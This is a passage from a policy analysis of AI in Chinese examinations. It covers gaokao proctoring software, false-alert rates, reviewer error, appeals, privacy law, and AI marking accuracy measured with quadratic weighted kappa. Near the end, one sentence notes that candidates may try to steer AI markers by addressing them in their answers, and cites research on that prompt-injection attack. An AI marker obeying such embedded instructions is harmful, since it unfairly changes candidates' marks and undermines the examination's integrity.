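Independent evidence from a different setting is discouraging. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Laura Bergmans and colleagues had 30 students in the Netherlands take a test at home under the American monitoring program Proctorio. They had asked six to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. The sample was tiny, and a webcam at home is very different from a fixed camera in an examination room. The result is therefore weak evidence about the Chinese systems, but it is a reason for buyers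 to ask for an independent test.

Examination authorities could run such a test during rehearsals by having volunteers cheat in agreed ways while others behave normally. Counting the alerts from a real examination is also useful, but it cannot show how much cheating the software missed.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a very accurate system would raise mostly false alerts, because cheats are rare. Suppose a million people sit an examination and 100 of them cheat. The software catches 99 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest candidates:

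100 × 0.99 = 99 correct alerts

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

That makes 10,098 alerts, fewer than 1 per cent of which are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 honest candidates.

The calculation assumes that the 1 per cent error rate applies to the whole examination. In many provinces, gaokao candidates sit six papers. If the rate applied to each paper, and the errors were independent, an honest candidate's chance of at least one false alert would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent.

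At the rates in the first example, the 12.9 million people who registered for the gaokao would generate about 130,000 alerts, or 16 per site. If the cheats were spread randomly, staff at about 85 per cent of sites would receive only false alarms.

### What human reviewers can and cannot fix

The time needed to review alerts for a million candidates is manageable. At two minutes per clip, 10,098 alerts would take about 337 hours. If they all came during one two-hour paper, 169 reviewers could handle them.

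Keeping the reviewers attentive is harder. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people searching cluttered pictures for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained it, but 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. In the example, almost exactly one alert in a hundred involves a real cheat.

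The table applies these figures to Hainan's three stages. It assumes that the first reviewer misses 30 per cent of the cheats and the two senior examiners miss 7 per cent each. It also assumes that each of the three wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest candidates they see, independently of the others.

| Stage | Cheats still under suspicion | Honest candidates still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
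| AI alert | 99 | 9,999 |
| First reviewer | 69 | 100 |
| Deputy chief examiner | 64 | 1 |
| Chief examiner | 60 | Almost none |

After the first review, most of the remaining suspects are innocent. The second stage clears nearly all of these innocent candidates, so Hainan's procedure could protect them very well. However, the procedure also fails to catch 40 of the 100 cheats, although the software missed only one.

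The protection disappears if the senior examiners simply agree with the first reviewer. In that case, 100 honest candidates would be punished along with 69 cheats. Some agreement is likely because all three people look at the same images, and a clip of someone picking up a dropped rubber may mislead them all in the same way. Ideally, the deputy chief examiner should judge the clip before learning what the first reviewer decided.

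Physical evidence is better still. The ministry treats bringing a phone, smart watch or pair of smart glasses into the room as cheating, whether or not the candidate uses it, so finding a device proves cheating in a way that a turned head does not. If a search finds nothing and the candidate's answers look normal, a few seconds of odd movement should not be enough to cancel a year's results.

Authorities could also mix staged clips of cheating into the footage that reviewers check. This would help keep reviewers alert and measure how often they miss cheating.

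### Contesting a finding

The 2012 order already covers video evidence. Staff who see misconduct on screen must immediately tell their colleagues in the room and keep the recording. The examinations authority can also use recordings to establish misconduct afterwards, so a candidate may leave the room without knowing that anything is wrong.

Before it imposes a penalty, the authority must check the evidence, explain its reasons and let the candidate respond. A candidate who faces a ban can ask for a hearing. After the decision, the candidate has 15 days to ask a higher authority for a review, which should take no more than 30 days. A candidate who still disagrees can apply for administrative reconsideration, a formal review within government, or go to court.

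These are substantial rights, but using them may take too long for the gaokao. A candidate who received a decision in late June and used the full period could wait until August for the review result. By then, many universities would have filled their places. Cases that depend on an AI alert should therefore have a faster review during the admissions season.

The order does not specifically give candidates a right to see the video. They need that right, and it should cover more than the clip the software selected, because earlier footage may show an innocent explanation. The authority should also disclose what triggered the alert and whether staff found any other evidence.

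### Faces, personal data and minors

Examiners use biometric checks before, during and after the gaokao to confirm each candidate's identity, according to Xinhua. China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive, so anyone who handles it must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for it, protect it strictly, and keep it no longer than necessary.

The law lets public bodies handle personal data without consent when their legal duties require it, so candidates probably cannot refuse the cameras and still sit the examination. The law also lets people refuse a fully automated decision that has a major effect on them. This right probably does not cover the findings of Hainan's system because human reviewers check them, which is another reason for the review to be more than a formality.

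Separate rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. Under them, an organisation may not make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would achieve the same purpose. Examination sites therefore need a manual check. They also need one for candidates whom face recognition wrongly rejects. If it wrongly rejected 0.1 per cent of the people who registered for the gaokao, 12,900 candidates would be stopped at the entrance.

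Many gaokao candidates are 17 and legally minors, but they are too old for the parental consent rule on recording lessons in primary schools. That rule would matter more if schools began monitoring ordinary tests, as the trade article predicts they will.

Qianshitong's system stores video locally and can use real exam-room footage to retrain its models. Local storage is safer than a public cloud while the equipment stays in place, but suppliers move leased units between regions, and candidates' video could move with them. The examinations authority should erase each unit before it leaves the site and forbid retraining on candidates' video unless there is a clear legal basis. Item 16 contains a general order to prevent privacy leaks, but it does not settle whether either measure is required.

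An accused candidate may need the recording, so the authority cannot delete everything on the last day. It could keep the relevant video until the appeal period ends and delete the rest on a date it announces in advance.

### Deterrence and its costs

Cameras can deter cheating if people expect punishment. In *Fighting Corruption in Education* (2017), Oana Borcan, Mikael Lindahl and Andreea Mitrut found that cheating in Romania's school-leaving examination fell after officials introduced cameras and credible threats of punishment, but the gap in scores between poor and better-off pupils grew. The cameras had no AI, and Romania had started with widespread fraud. Chinese examination rooms already have cameras and strict penalties, so adding AI will probably deter fewer people than the cameras did in Romania.

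The school in Shenzhen posted a notice at its entrance saying that it was using AI to monitor misconduct. Such a notice may discourage cheating even if the software is poor, but it may also make honest candidates afraid to stretch or look up and think. An invigilator who walks over after a false alert distracts the candidate and wastes their time, so a reviewer should watch the clip first unless the alert is urgent.

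AI could make supervision more consistent, since fatigue and personal ties to candidates' families do not affect software. It can also flag invigilators who help someone cheat. But the gain in consistency is limited if provinces buy different systems and set them to different sensitivities. The ministry could require the same accuracy test everywhere and publish each province's numbers of alerts, confirmed cases and successful appeals.

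Any definition of normal movement will suit some candidates better than others. A student in Hubei with cerebral palsy received 30 per cent more time for the 2026 gaokao. Global Times did not report whether AI monitored her room, but software that flags unusual movements could easily flag hers. Reviewers should know about such conditions before the examination starts, so that candidates do not have to explain a disability during it.

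If the ministry uses AI monitoring in the teacher qualification examination, it would be sensible to start by monitoring secure rooms and invigilators, where alerts are easier to verify. At the same time, it could test the software on candidates' behaviour without letting alerts affect anyone's result, and publish the error rates before deciding whether to use it on them.

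## Marking answers with AI

People still mark the written answers in China's most important examinations, although item 8 of the action plan promotes AI marking. In the gaokao, software scores the multiple-choice questions and helps officials check the human markers' work. In tests of spoken language and in ordinary schools, AI already assigns marks.

### From spoken tests to essays

AI marking in China began with speech tests. Since the late 2000s, software has scored the parts of the national Mandarin test in which candidates read aloud, while people have usually marked the part in which they speak freely. Applicants for a teaching licence need a result from this test, so AI marking already affects who may teach. Similar software later spread to spoken English tests in schools.

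Software can mark reading aloud more easily than spontaneous speech because it can compare the recording with a known text. *Evaluating automated evaluation systems for spoken English proficiency* cites correlations with human marks of 0.77 to 0.92 for Versant, an automated language test, but 0.57 to 0.68 for spontaneous answers in the TOEFL English test.

Trials with essays followed in the 2010s, when the ministry's examinations centre worked with iFlytek on marking written answers. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that about 60,000 schools were trying an essay-marking system that agreed with human markers about 92 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the marks varied. If human markers give 80 per cent of essays the same grade, a system that gives every essay that grade will agree with them 80 per cent of the time.

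### The 2026 gaokao

Shortly before the 2026 gaokao, a rumour spread that AI would mark the papers in Guangdong. China's official platform for correcting online rumours denied it on 5 June in *高考要用AI改卷？假的* (2026), saying that AI was strictly limited to work such as patrolling examination rooms. Twelve days later, the provincial examinations authority told reporters that AI was helping to check the quality of marking, according to China Youth Daily's *广东高考评卷引入人工智能技术辅助质检* (2026). In both accounts, people give the marks, but the denial went too far in suggesting that AI had no part in the marking process.

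Other provinces have similar arrangements. *“四评制”确保公正 全省2700多名评卷员为高考“加分”* (杨, 王 and 程, 2026) describes Jiangsu's system, and *山东省教育招生考试院负责人详解如何严格把控2026年高考评卷质量* (邢, 2026) describes Shandong's. *走进2026年高考评卷点* (Xinhua, 2026) covers marking centres in several places, including Chongqing.

| Place | Who marks the written answers | What software does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Two people, from a team of 6,197 | AI helps check the quality of marking | China Youth Daily |
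| Jiangsu | Two people, then a third and an expert group if they disagree | AI monitors the marking data in real time | 杨 and colleagues |
| Shandong | Two people, then a third and two experts if they disagree | Two separate algorithms score multiple-choice answers | 邢 |
| Chongqing | People | AI tracks each marker's scores | Xinhua |

In Chongqing, the software compares each marker's scores with their own earlier scores and with other markers' scores, which it can do without reading any answers. It could detect a marker who becomes harsher late in the day, but it would probably miss a single wrong mark. The Guangdong authority has not specified whether its AI reads the answers or only analyses the marks.

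No examinations authority is known to have announced AI marking for the written papers of the teacher qualification examination.

### Homework and school tests

*Beyond the bubble sheet* (Li, 2025) reports that a growing number of schools use AI to mark tests, mainly in subjects with standard answers, such as science and English. At Beijing No. 35 High School, an AI agent makes the first assessment of pupils' computer code, which the teacher used to check line by line. But educators told Xinhua that current systems can struggle with travel essays and with pupils' reasoning in some mathematics problems (*China's AI classroom revolution takes root*, 2026).

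The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* sets the main limits on marking with AI. A ministry committee produced it in May 2025, six months before the separate guide for teachers. The May guide allows teachers to use AI to help mark homework, check writing, look for plagiarism and report on what a pupil has not understood. It also suggests having several AI agents comment on a written project from different angles, such as its logic and technical quality.

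Schools may not use AI output directly as the conclusion of an assessment, and the guide tells teachers to avoid evaluating pupils directly with AI-generated content. A teacher can therefore ask AI to suggest a mark for a composition but must read the composition before deciding. The guide also warns against relying too much on AI plagiarism detectors.

The guide strictly forbids teachers to enter personal information or exam questions into AI tools. This makes it difficult to mark a school test with a chatbot, since the teacher normally has to enter the question. The guide does not distinguish between a public chatbot and a model on the school's own computers, or between next week's questions and last year's. Local authorities could settle both points through the "whitelist" of approved tools that the guide calls for them to create.

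The Chinese Ministry of Education's action plan is less cautious. Neither item 7, on homework, nor item 8, on examinations, requires a person to confirm the AI's mark.

### From answer sheet to final mark

Gaokao marking begins with scanning the answer sheets. In Jiangsu, staff did this with more than 30 scanners from 7 to 13 June. In Guangdong, the system hides each candidate's details, splits the scanned images by question and distributes the pieces to markers at random.

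An AI marker has to read the handwriting correctly before it can judge the answer, and a missed minus sign could lose a candidate several marks. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026), which concerns the examinations pupils in England take at about 16, notes that automated systems find handwritten equations and diagrams hard to mark reliably. Software should send unclear images to a person.

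Experts then write the scoring guide. At Peking University, they study the question writers' sample answers, mark a sample of scripts and revise the guide through three rounds of discussion. Tianjin's mathematics team found more than ten ways to solve the long questions and wrote a marking method for each. A current AI model could probably check whether a solution method not on the list was correct. It would still need guidance on how many marks to give an unfinished solution, because that depends on the examiners' conventions as well as on mathematics.

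Human markers have to pass a trial before they start. The equivalent for AI is calibration, in which staff give the model human-marked answers as examples or adjust its marks to match the human scale. They should then test the model on answers they didn't use for calibration.

Two people score each written answer without seeing the candidate's name. Guizhou averages their marks if the gap between them is within a set limit. If the gap is larger, a third person marks the answer, and the system averages the two closest marks. If those are also too far apart, experts decide the mark.

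During marking, Guangdong's system regularly gives markers sample scripts, which they must score correctly before they can go on. Shandong looks closely at answers that needed a third marker or received full marks or zero. In Chongqing, two teams add up the final scores by different methods and compare the results. All these checks would also be useful for an AI marker.

AI could be the only marker, the second marker or a checker. As a second marker, it would save a lot of work, but its marks would count toward the result. As a checker, it would only send doubtful scripts back to human markers, which would add work but give candidates more protection.

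### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers usually measure agreement between markers with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It penalises large disagreements more than small ones and allows for agreement by chance:

QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E)

*O* is the number of answers that received each pair of marks, and *E* is the number expected if the two markers' scores were unrelated. The weight, *w*, is the square of the difference between the two marks divided by the square of the largest possible difference. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

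Suppose a person and a machine each mark 100 answers out of two:

| | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Person gives 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Person gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The two marks differ by one on 20 answers, and a one-mark difference has a weight of 1² ÷ 2², or 0.25. The weighted disagreement is therefore 20 × 0.25 = 5. If the marks were unrelated, they would differ by one on 50 answers and by two on 12.5, for a weighted disagreement of 50 × 0.25 + 12.5 × 1 = 25. QWK is 1 − 5 ÷ 25, or 0.80.

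According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testing organisations generally consider quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) values above 0.70 acceptable and values above 0.80 strong. But *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) notes that QWK can be misleadingly high or low when most answers receive similar marks. It is therefore also worth reporting how many marks match exactly and how many differ by no more than one.

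### Agreement with human markers

In *TeachGrade*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to mark 3,829 answers to gaokao questions in several subjects. Without teacher-marked examples, the model's agreement with the human marks averaged 0.75 QWK. A system that drew on 20 teacher-marked answers for each type of task raised this to 0.85. Agreement was much higher on short answers in history (0.90) than in physics (0.70).

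However, *SAS-Bench* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses answers written by AI models imitating pupils of different abilities, not by real candidates. Eighteen subject experts then marked or reviewed these answers. Real scripts contain messier mistakes, crossed-out work and bad handwriting, so the system might do worse in a marking centre.

A total can also be correct when the marks for individual steps are wrong. In a mathematics example from Yan and colleagues, the model's first attempt gave one mark too many for differentiation and one too few for the conclusion, so its total of 4 out of 12 matched the teacher's. Even with teacher-marked examples, only 63 per cent of the marks for individual steps were exactly right. This matters for homework, where a pupil needs to know which step was wrong.

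For Chinese compositions, *HSKBenchmark* (2025) reports agreement of 0.80 (QWK) between human raters and a model built on Qwen3-8B. The compositions come from foreign learners who took a Chinese proficiency test between 1992 and 2005, so this result may not apply to gaokao essays by native speakers.

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with human agreement. In the study, 18 open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers, marked 1,000 essays by American pupils on a scale from 1 to 6. Four proprietary models marked the first 50.

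| Study | Answers | AI marker | QWK with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 3,829 simulated answers to gaokao questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with teacher-marked examples | 0.85 |
| *HSKBenchmark* | Compositions by foreign learners of Chinese | Model built on Qwen3-8B | 0.80 |
| Rangel and Davalos | 1,000 essays by American pupils | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model | 0.60 |
| Rangel and Davalos | 50 of the same essays | Claude Fable 5.1, the best proprietary model | 0.75 |

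Human markers reached 0.745 on the American essays, level with the best proprietary model. The sample had only 50 essays, so the model's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. Human markers can agree much more closely on short answers. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, a study of medical examinations, found a QWK of 0.90 to 0.92 between human markers, and 0.85 to 0.98 when the same person marked answers twice.

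Agreement between AI and human markers varies greatly between studies. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), which covers 65 studies, found that agreement mostly fell between 0.30 and 0.80. Figures from one examination may not apply to another, as the title of *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026) suggests. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found more encouraging results in Estonia, where models could mark national school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as people.

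China's examination authorities could run a much better test than any of these. Two people already mark every written gaokao answer independently, so the authorities could have an AI model mark past scripts in secret and compare its marks with both of theirs. Shandong alone had more than 4.32 million scripts in 2026. The authorities would need to publish the results by subject and mark range, because an overall average can hide serious errors.

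### Errors at the top and bottom

Suppose people give 1,000 essays the following marks:

| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 50 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Machine's mark | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The machine's marks match the human marks exactly on 90 per cent of the essays, and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.83, which counts as strong agreement. But the machine gives all 50 of the best essays a 4, so they rank below the 150 essays that people gave a 5. It also ranks the 50 worst essays above the 150 that deserved a 2.

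The example is artificial, but its errors at the top of the marking scale are realistic. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the open-weight models gave an average mark of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6. The typical model matched the human mark on only 3 per cent of the 72 essays that people had scored 5 or 6.

A study led by the University of Cambridge found the same pattern in 761 undergraduate essays and examination answers from three British universities. According to *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗* (张, 2026), AI models marked down first-class work, marked up weak work, and chose the same grade band as the human markers only about half the time. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

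An AI marker that pulls marks toward the middle would do the most harm in the gaokao, where the best universities choose among the highest-scoring candidates. This error would matter less in a licensing examination with a pass mark near the middle of the scale. A marker that takes two marks off everyone would leave the gaokao ranking unchanged but cause more candidates to fail an examination with a fixed pass mark.

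Calibration can correct much of the problem. Rangel and Davalos combined the average mark from the three best open-weight models with the essay's length, then used 100 human-marked essays to adjust the scale. QWK rose to 0.758, slightly above the human figure.

But this method would be risky in a real examination. In the example formula, doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or about 0.96 points out of 6, even if the models' marks stay the same. Length may predict human marks well in old scripts, but once coaching companies discovered that the formula rewards it, candidates would start padding their essays.

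### How many scripts need a third marker

If AI became the second marker, the authority would have to decide how far the AI's mark could differ from the person's before a third marking was needed. The table shows the effect of that limit for a gaokao composition worth 60 marks in a province with 720,000 candidates, as in Shandong. The assumptions are that the differences follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of four marks, and that a third marking takes three minutes.

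| Allowed gap | Share sent to a third marker | Scripts | Extra marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 marks | 31.7% | 228,000 | 11,400 hours |
| 6 marks | 13.4% | 96,000 | 4,800 hours |
| 8 marks | 4.6% | 33,000 | 1,600 hours |
| 10 marks | 1.2% | 9,000 | 450 hours |

With an allowed gap of six marks, people would do about 816,000 readings, compared with at least 1.44 million when two people mark every composition. At the prices in Rangel and Davalos's study, using AI to mark 720,000 essays similar to the American ones would cost between about $80 and $5,200, depending on the model.

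A wider allowed gap between the human and machine marks saves more time but leaves more mistakes in the results. If a person gives an essay 50, the machine gives it 42 and the allowed gap is eight, Guizhou's rule produces a final mark of 46. If the essay deserved 50, the candidate loses four marks without any further review.

Sending the script to a third marker does not always help. Suppose the allowed gap is six marks, and an unusual essay gets 54 from a person and 43 from the machine. A second person, called in as the third marker, gives it 48. The two closest marks are 48 and 43, so the result is their average, 45.5. If the two people had been the only markers, their marks would have been within the allowed gap and the result would have been 51. An authority that uses AI as a second marker should therefore leave out the machine's mark whenever it calls in another person.

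### Failures and how to spot them

Studies conflict on whether AI marking favours longer essays. The Cambridge-led study found that AI gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Rangel and Davalos found that length affected models' marks less than human markers' marks, and that the models gave short essays too many marks and long ones too few. The authority should therefore test whether its own model rewards padding by adding a paragraph with no new content to essays that people have already marked and checking whether the marks rise.

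It can test the effect of stock phrases in the same way, by adding a memorised opening or a famous quotation unrelated to the argument. Lai and colleagues warn that the position of key phrases can affect AI marks. In a short answer, a candidate might get credit for writing the expected term without understanding it.

Unusual but good answers are harder to protect because several models may make the same mistake. For 36 essays in the American study, at least two-thirds of the models gave a mark two or more points away from the human mark. Human markers had given most of these essays a 5 or 6. The 2026 composition in Jiangsu asked candidates how their understanding of a word had changed, which invites personal answers that may not resemble any sample script. People should read every script that either marker places near the top, as well as a random sample of the rest.

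AI and human markers can agree well overall while their scores still differ for some groups of candidates. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* compared Qwen with human markers on 505 English essays by Chinese high school pupils. The overall scores were similar, but the model put more weight on grammar, vocabulary and complex sentences, while the human markers tolerated small mistakes and cared more about content and presentation. In a Chinese examination, this weighting could disadvantage candidates who learned Mandarin as a second language, but a system that marked only the text could be fairer to candidates with untidy handwriting.

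To check the machine for bias, the authority could take scripts with the same human mark and compare the machine's marks by candidates' region, first language and disability. If those marks had a standard deviation of four, about 250 scripts from each group would usually be enough to detect a one-mark difference. The comparison would miss any bias that the machine shares with human markers, so a mixed panel should re-mark some scripts without knowing who wrote them.

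Model updates can make marking worse. In Rangel and Davalos's study, GLM-5.3 had a QWK of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the older GLM-5.2, and MiniMax's newer model also did worse than its older one. The authority should keep one version for the whole marking period and run it on the same sample scripts every day to detect changes in its marking. A sudden rise in third markings can also be a sign of a change. If the machine in the earlier example became three marks harsher, the share of scripts whose two marks differ by more than six would rise from about 13 to 24 per cent.

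Candidates may also try to steer an AI marker's score by addressing the marker directly in their answers, an attack that *"Important You should give me full credits!"* (2026) explores.

### Responsibility and appeals

AI's main advantages are speed and consistency. Shandong began marking on 11 June and planned to publish results on the 25th, which took more than 3,700 teachers and academics away from their other work. In the Cambridge-led study, models gave almost exactly the same mark when given the same essay again. However, a model can also repeat the same error, so a biased one could affect all 720,000 candidates in Shandong, whereas one harsh human marker affects a small share of the answers.

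Someone also has to be responsible for the mark. England's examinations regulator, Ofqual (2026), does not allow AI alone to determine a student's mark. The Cambridge-led report likewise recommends that people decide final marks and use AI as a "second pair of eyes". Many students told the researchers that they would feel cheated if AI marked their work.

China's current appeals process would give candidates little protection against a bad AI mark. Provinces usually let gaokao candidates request a check of their results, but staff look only for unmarked answers and addition errors. Checks of Jiangxi's teacher interview results are similarly limited. Such a narrow check is easier to defend when two people have read the answer independently than when one of the markers was software with an unknown error rate.

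If AI marks ever count in the gaokao or the teacher qualification examination, the examination authority should tell candidates before they register. It should keep the AI mark, the human marks and the version of the model until the appeal period ends. A candidate who appeals should get a new mark from a person who has not seen the earlier ones. If appeals reveal the same mistake in several scripts, the authority should check all the other scripts for it, because most affected candidates will not have appealed.

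Homework needs much lighter rules than examinations because mistakes are easy to correct. Letting AI mark routine exercises is sensible as long as the teacher checks a sample and reads anything that counts toward a report or final grade.

For the teacher qualification examination, AI would be most useful at first for checking the marks people have given to written cases and essays. It could flag large differences between its marks and theirs, especially near the pass line, without changing any marks. Another person would then mark the flagged answers without seeing the AI mark. The authority would learn how often the software found a real mistake, and candidates would risk very little if it was wrong.
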